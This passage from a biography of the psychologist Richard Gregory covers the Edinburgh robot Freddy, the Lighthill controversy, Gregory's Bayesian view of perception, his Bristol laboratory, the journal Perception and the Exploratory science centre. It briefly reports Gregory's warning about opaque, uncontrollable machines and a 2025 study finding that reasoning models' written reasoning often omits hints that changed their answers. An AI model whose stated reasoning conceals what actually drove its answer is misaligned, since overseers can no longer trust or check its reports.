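Stephen Salter, the engineer who had built Gregory's telescope camera, designed the low-cost equipment with Harry Barrow. Their paper on it came out in 1970. Salter also helped to build the next version, which began operating in May 1971 and could pick things up by gripping them between two flat plates.

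Gregory later said of the department that "we built the robot called FREDDY", but Ambler places the robot work in Michie's group, and Freddy's best-known achievement came three years after Gregory left. In 1973 Freddy II could assemble a toy car and a toy boat from a jumbled heap of parts. It had learned the outline of each wooden part in every position the part could rest in. It searched the table for parts whose outlines matched and picked them up. If it found no match, it pushed its hands through the heap to break it up and looked again.

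This was a modest working example of Gregory's claim that seeing relies on stored knowledge. According to *Edinburgh Freddy Robot*, a history kept by the university's Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute (AIAI), assembling both toys took about 16 hours because the computing power available to control movement was limited. The main computer originally had about 200 kilobytes of memory (64k words of 24 bits each). Someone also had to program the assembly as a long list of positions for the gripper, so the method didn't carry over easily to other jobs.

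### "We were too early"

Gregory called the Edinburgh project "only partially successful". He said, "We were too early. Computers were simply not up to it", and added that the researchers weren't up to it either, because they didn't know how to program. Longuet-Higgins learned to program very well, but Gregory never learned properly, which he blamed on having to run the department. He missed Cambridge and found Edinburgh beautiful but freezing.

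Howe gives more weight to disagreements among the founders, which he says damaged the work from the start. Michie mainly wanted design principles for intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted computer models that would explain how minds work. These aims call for different decisions about what to build and how to judge it. An engineer would be satisfied with a robot that assembles a car by a method no brain would use, but a psychologist would learn very little from it. Gregory mentioned the personal side only briefly, saying that Longuet-Higgins and Michie "didn't get on terribly well".

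Howe had ties to both Gregory and Michie. The University of Edinburgh's *About Jim Howe* says that he had been Gregory's research assistant in Cambridge and was a founding member of the department. He started a software company with Michie in 1969 and took over the Bionics laboratory when Gregory resigned in 1970.

He is more positive than Gregory about the results. Besides Freddy II, he points to the programming language POP-2, which supported much later British research, and to an interactive computer system that several people could use at once, the second of its kind to open in the UK. These came mostly from Michie's side of the department. Gregory didn't dispute that the department had done good work and launched good careers, but said, "I myself did not benefit from it".

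Both explanations seem right. The 16-hour toys show how little the computers could do, but faster machines would not have settled what the department was for. After Gregory left, the university split it into separate departments within a School of Artificial Intelligence, under a steering committee, but the senior staff kept quarrelling. Longuet-Higgins eventually moved to Sussex University.

### Social implications of intelligent machines

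Every year the Edinburgh researchers held a workshop with colleagues from Stanford and MIT and published a book of papers. The 1971 volume, *Machine Intelligence 6*, included Gregory's paper "Social Implications of Intelligent Machines".

Gregory defined intelligence as "appropriate novelty". Random numbers are new but don't suit any particular occasion, and a railway timetable gives suitable answers that somebody worked out beforehand, so neither counts as intelligent. The definition helps to explain why he wanted a machine that could "draw interesting analogies and make puns", an ambition quoted in his Times Higher Education obituary, since a pun has to be both new and fitting. The weakness of the definition is that somebody must decide what is appropriate, and people often disagree about that.

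Gregory argued that nobody could forecast the social effects of intelligent machines without a model of society. This closely resembles his argument about the radio, since engineers can't tell what a new machine will do in a society they don't understand. His argument is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of these effects.

He then asked who is to blame when a machine acting as a judge makes a mistake. A human judge can explain a decision, answer criticism and lose the job, but switching off a machine punishes nobody. Its designers may never have imagined the case, and the officials who installed it may not know how it reached its decision, so each could reasonably blame someone else.

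Gregory's most serious warning came from his theory of perception. If people rely on brain fictions, intelligent machines would need fictions of their own. He warned that people might be unable to understand these fictions, and that the machines might be outside direct human control.

The two dangers are connected. When a machine follows fixed steps, a supervisor can check each one against the instructions. If it acts instead on its own model of the world, the supervisor sees only what it does, which may depend on an assumption nobody else shares. People can usually understand one another because they have similar senses and lives, but a machine may not share them.

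He also asked whether the morality of machines should change as human morality changes. A machine judge built in 1960 with permanently fixed values would have gone on favouring the death penalty for murder after Parliament had ended it. A machine that could revise its values might keep up with such changes, but its values might also change in ways that nobody wanted.

This last question was speculation, since nobody in 1971 knew how to give a machine any morality. But the warnings about blame and control apply to any machine that people trust with important decisions and can't understand, whether or not it has values. Gregory nevertheless ended the paper with guarded hope.

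### Lighthill and the televised debate

By then the quarrels in Edinburgh had reached the Science Research Council, which paid for much of the work. Howe says this was why the Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, to review the whole field. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the Council also steered him somewhat early on, although the report was supposed to be independent. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called his report a "highly personal view" based on two months of reading and talking to people. He consulted Gregory, who had moved to Bristol, among others.

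Lighthill divided the field into three kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Aim | Lighthill's view |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced automation | Machines that replace people in particular jobs | Clear aims and respectable progress, though less than people had hoped |
| Computer-based study of the nervous system | Models to compare with data from brains and behaviour | The same |
| Building robots | Machines that mimic human abilities and link the other two kinds of work | Unclear aims and the most disappointing progress |

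He argued that automation belonged naturally with engineering, and models of the nervous system with biology and psychology. Only robot building could join them into one subject, so if the case for it was weak, there was little reason to treat artificial intelligence as a single field. Agar notes the irony that Michie had drawn a very similar map in the 1960s, with a question mark on the bridge between its two areas.

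In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate on Lighthill's report at the Royal Institution in London, according to AIAI's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017). The programme description, *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, takes its title from a claim by Lighthill, who was very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the largest computers. Gregory, Michie and John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, argued against him.

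The three had different reasons for defending the field. Michie wanted to build intelligent robots. McCarthy, in the *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973) held in the SAILDART archive, defined artificial intelligence as the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from their applications and from how humans or animals realise them. Gregory cared about how humans realise them, and had gone to Edinburgh to learn about human vision by building a machine that could see. Lighthill doubted that robots could provide this kind of link between machines and the study of humans.

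Still, Gregory's interests were fairly close to Lighthill's. Lighthill approved of computer models of vision as long as researchers checked them against real data. Longuet-Higgins, in a published comment that Agar quotes, agreed that the main justification for the field was what it could reveal about human thought. He objected only that Lighthill cared more about the brain's hardware than its software. Gregory had left Cambridge over much the same complaint about physiologists.

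McCarthy (1974) told the producer that the BBC had edited the debate fairly. His one complaint was that the programme left out a jibe at Lighthill for saying that his own subject, hydrodynamics, was also partly exhausted. McCarthy thought it could have helped viewers judge how seriously to take Lighthill's pessimism about robots.

The report did great damage to British artificial intelligence, and Howe says the loss of confidence lasted a decade. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, blamed Lighthill for a "shotgun divorce" between the researchers who studied minds and those who built useful systems. In Edinburgh, however, the partnership between the two groups was already failing. Gregory had left two years before Lighthill finished his report. In a 1982 letter cited by Agar, Lighthill said the difficulties there had driven out both Gregory and Longuet-Higgins. This claim suited Lighthill's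 own case, but it agrees fairly well with Howe's history.

### Machines that weigh probabilities

Gregory still believed in the project in 2006. Gregory, in *The future*, said that the early researchers had failed to put perception into machines but had learned "how damn clever the brain is". He wanted programs that would generalise from past experience, use the resulting knowledge to interpret signals from their sensors, and form hypotheses. They should do this by Bayesian inference, the mathematics of revising a belief in the light of evidence:

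new odds = starting odds × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. The hollow mask shows how this could work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experience makes a face 1,000 times more likely to bulge outwards than to be hollow, and that the shading and the two eyes' views are 50 times more likely if this face is hollow. Dividing 1,000 by 50 gives odds of 20 to 1 that it bulges, so the viewer wrongly sees a normal face. Closer up, the two eyes' views differ more, and if the evidence for a hollow face rises to 2,000 to 1, the odds become 2 to 1 that it is hollow and the illusion breaks.

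This also gave Gregory an answer to the question he had once put to Russell about where starting odds come from. In his machines, they would come from experience. He objected to programs that follow fixed steps of reasoning and take no account of uncertainty, but he put this loosely when he said that Bayesian methods should replace "little algorithms", since a computer needs an algorithm to calculate probabilities too.

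Later machines support his warning about opaque reasoning and part of his hope for machine vision. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints to the answers into test questions and checked whether AI models' written reasoning mentioned them. When the hints changed the answers, the reasoning mentioned them about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek R1. People can therefore read a machine's written reasoning and still be unable to tell how it reached its answer. In vision, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes robots that use camera images to fold an origami fox and pack a lunch box. The robots learned from large collections of examples, as Gregory had recommended, but their designers didn't program them to compare explicit hypotheses by Bayes's rule. Building them also hasn't explained how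 people see, which Gregory had gone to Edinburgh to find out.

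## Bristol from 1970: the laboratory, the journal, the books and the Exploratory

Gregory moved to Bristol in 1970 because he wanted a small laboratory of his own again. He told Web of Stories that he didn't know the city, but it was near London and the medical school had rooms he could move straight into. After Edinburgh he was "fed up with dealing with buildings". Tom Troscianko wrote in the University of Bristol obituary that the invitation originally came from W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute who had built robots that steered themselves.

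### The Brain and Perception Laboratory

The laboratory occupied one corridor of the anatomy department. As Gregory recalled in *Work at the Brain and Perception lab in Bristol*, it had about ten rooms, a small workshop and a darkroom. The Medical Research Council paid for it. About every three years he wrote to the Council and went to see its staff, and they renewed the grant "without any fuss".

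Troscianko arrived in 1978 and was amazed to find a flight simulator built like a model railway turned on its side. The landscape stood upright because the laboratory was taller than it was wide. Machinery drove telescopes across it, and their images appeared on a screen. The simulator later got a zoom, which Gregory's team made by spinning a pan of mercury on a record turntable. The surface of a spinning liquid curves into a mirror with a focal length of

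f = g / 2ω²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. At the usual record speeds of 33⅓, 45 and 78 turns a minute, this gives about 40, 22 and 7 cm. Changing the speed therefore changed the magnification. Gregory was less keen on using computers to run experiments.

At Bristol, Gregory continued his Cambridge work on random noise in the nerves, but most of the research was about perception as hypothesis, including work on the café wall illusion. He recalled that many people had thought his talk of rules and strategies in the brain was vague or even "a bit occult" until computers made the idea familiar.

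Times Higher Education says the research had applications in treating Parkinson's disease, but Gregory's own curriculum vitae, *Professor Emeritus Richard Langton Gregory*, lists only "clinical implications" for it. His more modest wording is probably safer, since neither source describes a treatment.

He also had plenty of time for other work. In 1972 he made a second expedition to study *Copilia*, a tiny sea creature whose eye scans a scene like an early television camera. He spent the summer of 1973 at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey, working on a new version of his solid-image microscope, and later sat on Ministry of Defence committees on radar and pilots' vision.

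Gregory formally retired in 1988, at 65, and moved to a desk in the psychology department, where he worked until a few days before his death. In December 2009 his colleagues held a party to celebrate the 21 years he had kept working since his retirement.

### The journal *Perception*

Gregory had long believed that philosophy, technology, physiology and psychology helped one another. In 1972 he started *Perception* with Pion, a small London company, as a journal that could publish work from all four fields. According to Troscianko, it took papers on a wider range of subjects than other journals, from art to philosophy.

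He also used its editorials to start arguments. In 2010 he wrote one about the idea that the arts had stagnated compared with the sciences, and invited a reply. According to a note in the reply, *Art versus science*, its author was still revising it in response to Gregory's comments when Gregory died.

The journal published scientists who disagreed with Gregory, which speaks well for him as an editor. The entry for *Perception* in OpenAlex, an open index of research, features three of the journal's best-known papers, two of them by scientists who explained seeing quite differently from him. David Lee's 1976 paper on judging the time left before a collision supports Gibson's side. In the 1972 paper, Horace Barlow tried to explain perception by the activity of small numbers of nerve cells. The third paper is the 1999 experiment in which about half of the people counting basketball passes failed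 to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

SAGE now publishes *Perception*, for which OpenAlex lists nearly 8,800 items and about 176,000 citations. Recent papers average about one citation each on OpenAlex's two-year measure, far fewer than the journal's famous papers. Verstraten, Meese and colleagues recalled in *Selecting Perception as the outlet for your research* (2022) that the journal used to send almost every submission to reviewers, while prestigious journals reportedly rejected more than 60% without review. An online companion, *i-Perception*, started in 2010. Peter Thompson, the longest-serving editor-in-chief of the two journals, stepped down in August 2024 (Verstraten, Meese and colleagues, *Changing of the guard*, 2024).

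### The books

*Eye and Brain* came out while Gregory was still in Cambridge, but he produced all four later editions in Bristol, the last in 1997. In it he covers light, the eye, illusions, art and whether people have to learn to see, and argues throughout that the brain looks for the best interpretation of limited data. The book appeared in twelve languages. Mind Hacks' *Richard Gregory has left the building* (2010) says that "virtually every undergraduate" of the previous 30 years had probably read it, which is an exaggeration even if it means only psychology students. Troscianko compares it to Richard Feynman's lectures on physics. The comparison is fair for its influence, but a beginner can read *Eye and Brain* in a few evenings, whereas Feynman's lectures are a demanding course.

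*The Intelligent Eye* (1970) grew out of the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, a yearly series for young people, which Gregory gave in 1967–68 and the BBC televised. The book was mostly about how people see objects in pictures. Gregory also speculated that human language had taken over rules the brain first developed for making sense of images. A difficulty is that apes also see objects very well but haven't developed a language like ours.

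*Mind in Science* (1981) was a history of explanations in psychology and physics. One of its themes was that technology changes what people can think about. Gregory's favourite example was the sentence "There are mountains on the back of the Moon". He said that philosophers used to call it meaningless because nobody could check it, until spacecraft went round and looked. But the best-known use of the example, in A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), makes the opposite point. Ayer held that the sentence had a meaning because people knew what observation would settle it, even though nobody could yet make the trip.

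From 1977 to 1987 Gregory also edited *The Oxford Companion to the Mind* (1987), an encyclopedia of brain science, psychology and philosophy, and wrote many of its entries. In his last book, *Seeing Through Illusions* (2009), he returned to classifying illusions by their causes and asking what each kind reveals about the brain.

Most of his public honours came late. He became a CBE in the 1989 New Year Honours. The Royal Society's record, *Gregory; Richard Langton (1923–2010)*, dates his election as a Fellow to 12 March 1992, when he was 68 and had been officially retired for over three years. That year the Society also gave him its Michael Faraday prize for communicating science, especially, according to his curriculum vitae, for his books and for founding the Exploratory.

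### Oppenheimer's example

The Exploratory was a science centre in Bristol where visitors handled the exhibits. Gregory traced his interest in such places to the Oxford Street exhibition, but the model was the Exploratorium in San Francisco. Its founder, Frank Oppenheimer, was a physicist and the younger brother of Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Gregory wrote in *Frank Oppenheimer and the Exploratorium* that Frank was appalled by how little the government, the military and the public understood science. He hoped that people who absorbed its standards would make better decisions about how to use it.

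Oppenheimer came to a lecture on illusions that Gregory gave in San Francisco in 1969, and the two became friends. They discussed how visitors could do experiments on their own perception. In *The Exploratory* (2006), Gregory said that these discussions were "really what got The Exploratorium going". In *Origins of the Bristol Exploratory* (1987), he had claimed only "some small contributions" to the exhibits on perception. The 1987 account is more believable, partly because he had checked it against letters and diaries.

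Gregory gained some experience of making exhibitions in the 1970s. He worked for three years on one about illusion at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London, with the art historian Ernst Gombrich and the Institute's Roland Penrose. Oppenheimer lent them Sheila Grinell, who had trained the Exploratorium's guides. Gregory also helped to design a perception gallery at the Natural History Museum, then criticised it in a 1978 editorial in *Perception*. Roger Miles, who was in charge of the exhibition, responded by asking him to redesign it.

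### Learning by handling things

Gregory based his case for hands-on science on S.B., who could make sense of a lathe by sight only after he had felt it. An image in the eye isn't hard, hot or sharp, so people have to find out by touch which objects are. In *The philosophy behind The Exploratory*, Gregory said he wanted to extend S.B.'s experience to children and adults with normal sight. He thought of a child as a sort of scientist who bumbles about and notices connections. He believed pushing buttons and watching videos wouldn't be enough unless people already knew what these were about.

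He also used an example from teaching philosophers in Cambridge. He showed them a dim light and a bright light and asked them to set a third halfway between, and they disagreed about where halfway was. They would normally have replied that it depended on what he meant by "halfway", but with the lights in front of them they had to think about how anyone could measure an experience.

In *Hands-on Science*, written for a talk at the Vatican, Gregory (2001) added evidence from animals. In an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, one kitten walked around while a second, linked to it, rode in a basket and saw much the same things. Gregory reported that the second kitten stayed "effectively blind". This is too strong, because the kittens that rode in the basket couldn't use sight to guide their movements at first, but soon learned to once they were free to walk around.

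None of this shows that handling a gyroscope teaches anyone physics. S.B. had wanted to use a lathe for years and knew what one was for, so touch added to an idea he already had. A child who picks up a gyroscope may have no such idea. In 1987 Gregory rightly called the link between practical experience and abstract understanding the Exploratory's "basic assumption".

### What an exhibit asked of a visitor

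Gregory thought the word "exhibit" too passive, so he called the things in the Exploratory "plores". The guides were called "pilots". Visitors could build an arch of blocks and take away the board behind it to see whether the arch stayed up, or explain why a mirror seems to swap left and right but not top and bottom.

One plore was an elliptical snooker table. An ellipse has two points inside it, called foci, and the lines from them to any point on the edge meet the edge at equal angles. Because a ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrives, a player could hit a ball from one focus in any direction and it would nearly always strike a ball at the other. But a player could enjoy the table without discovering why this happened.

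Stebbings (1997), in *The urge to have a go is irresistible*, reported on a family's visit to the Exploratory with two brothers, aged 11 and 8. The older boy pedalled to generate electricity and was interested to find how much more power a television or radio needed than a light bulb. The younger one had difficulty reading, so he had to work out what to do by trying things, and their mother wanted more instructions in pictures. She also noticed that the boys spent only a short time on each thing before being drawn to the next.

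### Hand-waving and handle-turning

In 1987 Michael Shortland argued in *Nature* that science centres made too much of science being fun. Gregory agreed that much of science is tedious, difficult and sometimes dangerous, and in 2001 he wrote that many science centres did trivialise science.

He also saw that ordinary experience can teach the wrong physics. Things normally stop when people stop pushing them, so children tend to believe, as Aristotle did, that motion needs a continuing push. A science centre can float a puck on air, with nearly no friction, and let children see it keep going. Even then they may need help, because, as Gregory said in *Informal teaching*, "phenomena do not speak for themselves". Nobody could work out how thunder is related to lightning just by watching a storm, or rediscover the whole history of science alone.

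His answer was to divide learning into three stages: hands-on experience, "hand-waving" explanation in ordinary words, and "handle-turning" mathematics. He illustrated this with a spinning wheel. Suppose the wheel is upright and someone tilts it to the right. Of the parts of the rim at the front and back, one is moving up and the other down. The tilt forces both to change direction, and they resist by pushing in opposite directions, which swivels the wheel to the left or right. The parts at the top and bottom only shift sideways and hardly resist. A visitor who has felt the wheel twist can follow this without an equation and predict which way it will turn, but calculating how fast it turns takes mathematics.

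This is a good reply to Shortland, but it changes the original claim, because learning now depends largely on explanation, which somebody has to provide. Gregory suggested adding quieter "Explanatories" to science centres, and admitted that schools and universities might already be the Explanatories people needed.

He also proposed ways to test whether visitors had understood anything. They could show this by predicting what an apparatus would do, spotting the same principle in two very different things, working out the hidden parts of a mechanism, or getting a scientific joke. He thought the best evidence might be that a visitor saw why it mattered that nothing had happened. These are sensible tests, especially the first, which would be easy to run before and after a visit. In 1987 he had expected the Exploratory to be "a wonderful research resource", but in 2001, after it had closed, he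 wrote that hard data on what people learned was still not readily available.

### Four founding dates

Sources date the Exploratory's founding to 1978, 1981, 1984 or 1987. Gregory's 1987 account makes it possible to say what happened in each year:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1978 | Gregory criticised the Natural History Museum gallery in *Perception* |
| 1981 | He sought advice, wrote to Oppenheimer about the idea and approached the Nuffield Foundation |
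| 1982 | Planning meetings in Bristol led to a committee of trustees |
| 1984 | The first public exhibition, at the British Association's meeting in Norwich |
| 4 February 1987 | The centre opened in the Victoria Rooms, Bristol |
| 1989 | It moved to Temple Meads station |
| 1 September 1999 | It closed |

The 1978 date in Gregory's curriculum vitae and the History of Modern Biomedicine profile is too early, because on 2 June 1981 he told Oppenheimer that he had been "mulling over the idea" of starting something, perhaps in London, and thought of calling it the Hypothesorium. The other three dates are reasonable. *Our history*, the timeline of the successor centre, We The Curious, gives 1984, and *You won't believe what At-Bristol looked like* (Holmes, 2015) gives 1987.

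The Exploratory is often said to have been Britain's first hands-on science centre, which may depend on whether its travelling exhibitions count. Launch Pad, a gallery at London's Science Museum that Gregory helped to plan, and Techniquest in Cardiff both opened in 1986. The Exploratory's travelling exhibitions came before them, but its own premises opened a few months after them.

Gregory had only about two months to prepare the Norwich exhibition, and a £20,000 grant from a Sainsbury family trust, which he got with the help of a former student, David Sainsbury. He risked the whole grant on working exhibits, probably without his committee's full support. The workshop floor was under repair, so five people built most of the exhibits in six weeks in the corridor and research rooms of his laboratory. The exhibition went well, and together with a follow-up in Bristol it led Nuffield to give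 £250,000 in 1985.

Finding a building was much harder. Gregory, who had come to Bristol partly to avoid dealing with buildings, lost a tobacco warehouse, a waterside site and several other places in turn. He called the search "worse than a nightmare" because it went on day after day for years.

### Temple Meads and the successor

At the Victoria Rooms, the Exploratory had 500 square metres, more than 80 plores and about 2,000 visitors a week. At Temple Meads, it had two floors of Isambard Kingdom Brunel's old railway station. In *Science, world?*, Redfearn (1997) put attendance at 200,000 a year, which fits Gregory's figure of two million in ten years there. Gregory called these visitors "two million kids", but they included parents and teachers.

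The Exploratory then applied for National Lottery money for the millennium. The Independent reported that it could get the money only if it had a new building. Gregory discussed the project as it grew in letters to the chemist and art collector Alfred Bader (Bader and Gregory, 1998). He was pleased at first, reporting in January 1997 that £42 million had come through and that he thought it "rational to be optimistic". That July he expected the new director, Martin Freeth of the BBC, to be excellent. By July 1998 he was complaining of "almost no time to think" and worried that such projects had no long-term funding.

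Freeth planned a centre with a television studio, where visitors would carry smart cards that adjusted the exhibits to their age and interests. It would be very different from a converted station full of home-made apparatus. He argued that nobody could build a hands-on exhibit about relativity, but that a virtual world could let people change the speed of light and see what happened.

The disagreement became public just before the Exploratory closed. On 30 August 1999 the journalist Charles Arthur reported a dispute over its fate, under a headline about £97 million spent on a "silly" revamp. Katherine Hann, by then the director of the new centre, replied two days later in *Right of Reply* (Hann, 1999). She praised Gregory's work but said that hands-on methods were best for the science of the 18th and 19th centuries, such as light, electricity and magnetism. She said newer science needed other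 techniques, which would still be interactive.

Hann had a point, and Gregory partly accepted it. In his Vatican paper he asked whether anyone could "interact with abstractions, hands-on". He quoted with approval a mathematician who began to feel that he understood a four-dimensional cube when he turned one around on a computer. But a computer exhibit doesn't guarantee more science. The Museums Association's *Explore, @Bristol* (2009) found the amount and quality of science in the new centre's exhibits "questionable", and described teenagers having a great time in a sports section that taught them little. Shortland had made much the same complaint about the older centres.

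The new centre, At-Bristol, opened in 2000 in a former railway goods shed on the harbourside. The £97 million also paid for a wildlife centre and public squares, so it overstates the cost of replacing the Exploratory. Gregory's worry about long-term funding proved right for the wildlife centre, which closed in 2007. The science centre did better, with attendance of more than 300,000 a year according to Attractions Management's *Millennium Innovation* (2016), about 50% more than the Exploratory had drawn.

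The science centre changed its name to We The Curious in 2017, and later built an exhibition around seven questions chosen from more than 10,000 collected from people in Bristol. A fire closed it in 2022, and it reopened in July 2024. Gregory had sat on the project's board in 1997–98, but by 2006 he thought that most science centres had become too grand. He preferred the Exploratorium, which he said looked "a bit like the back of an old garage".
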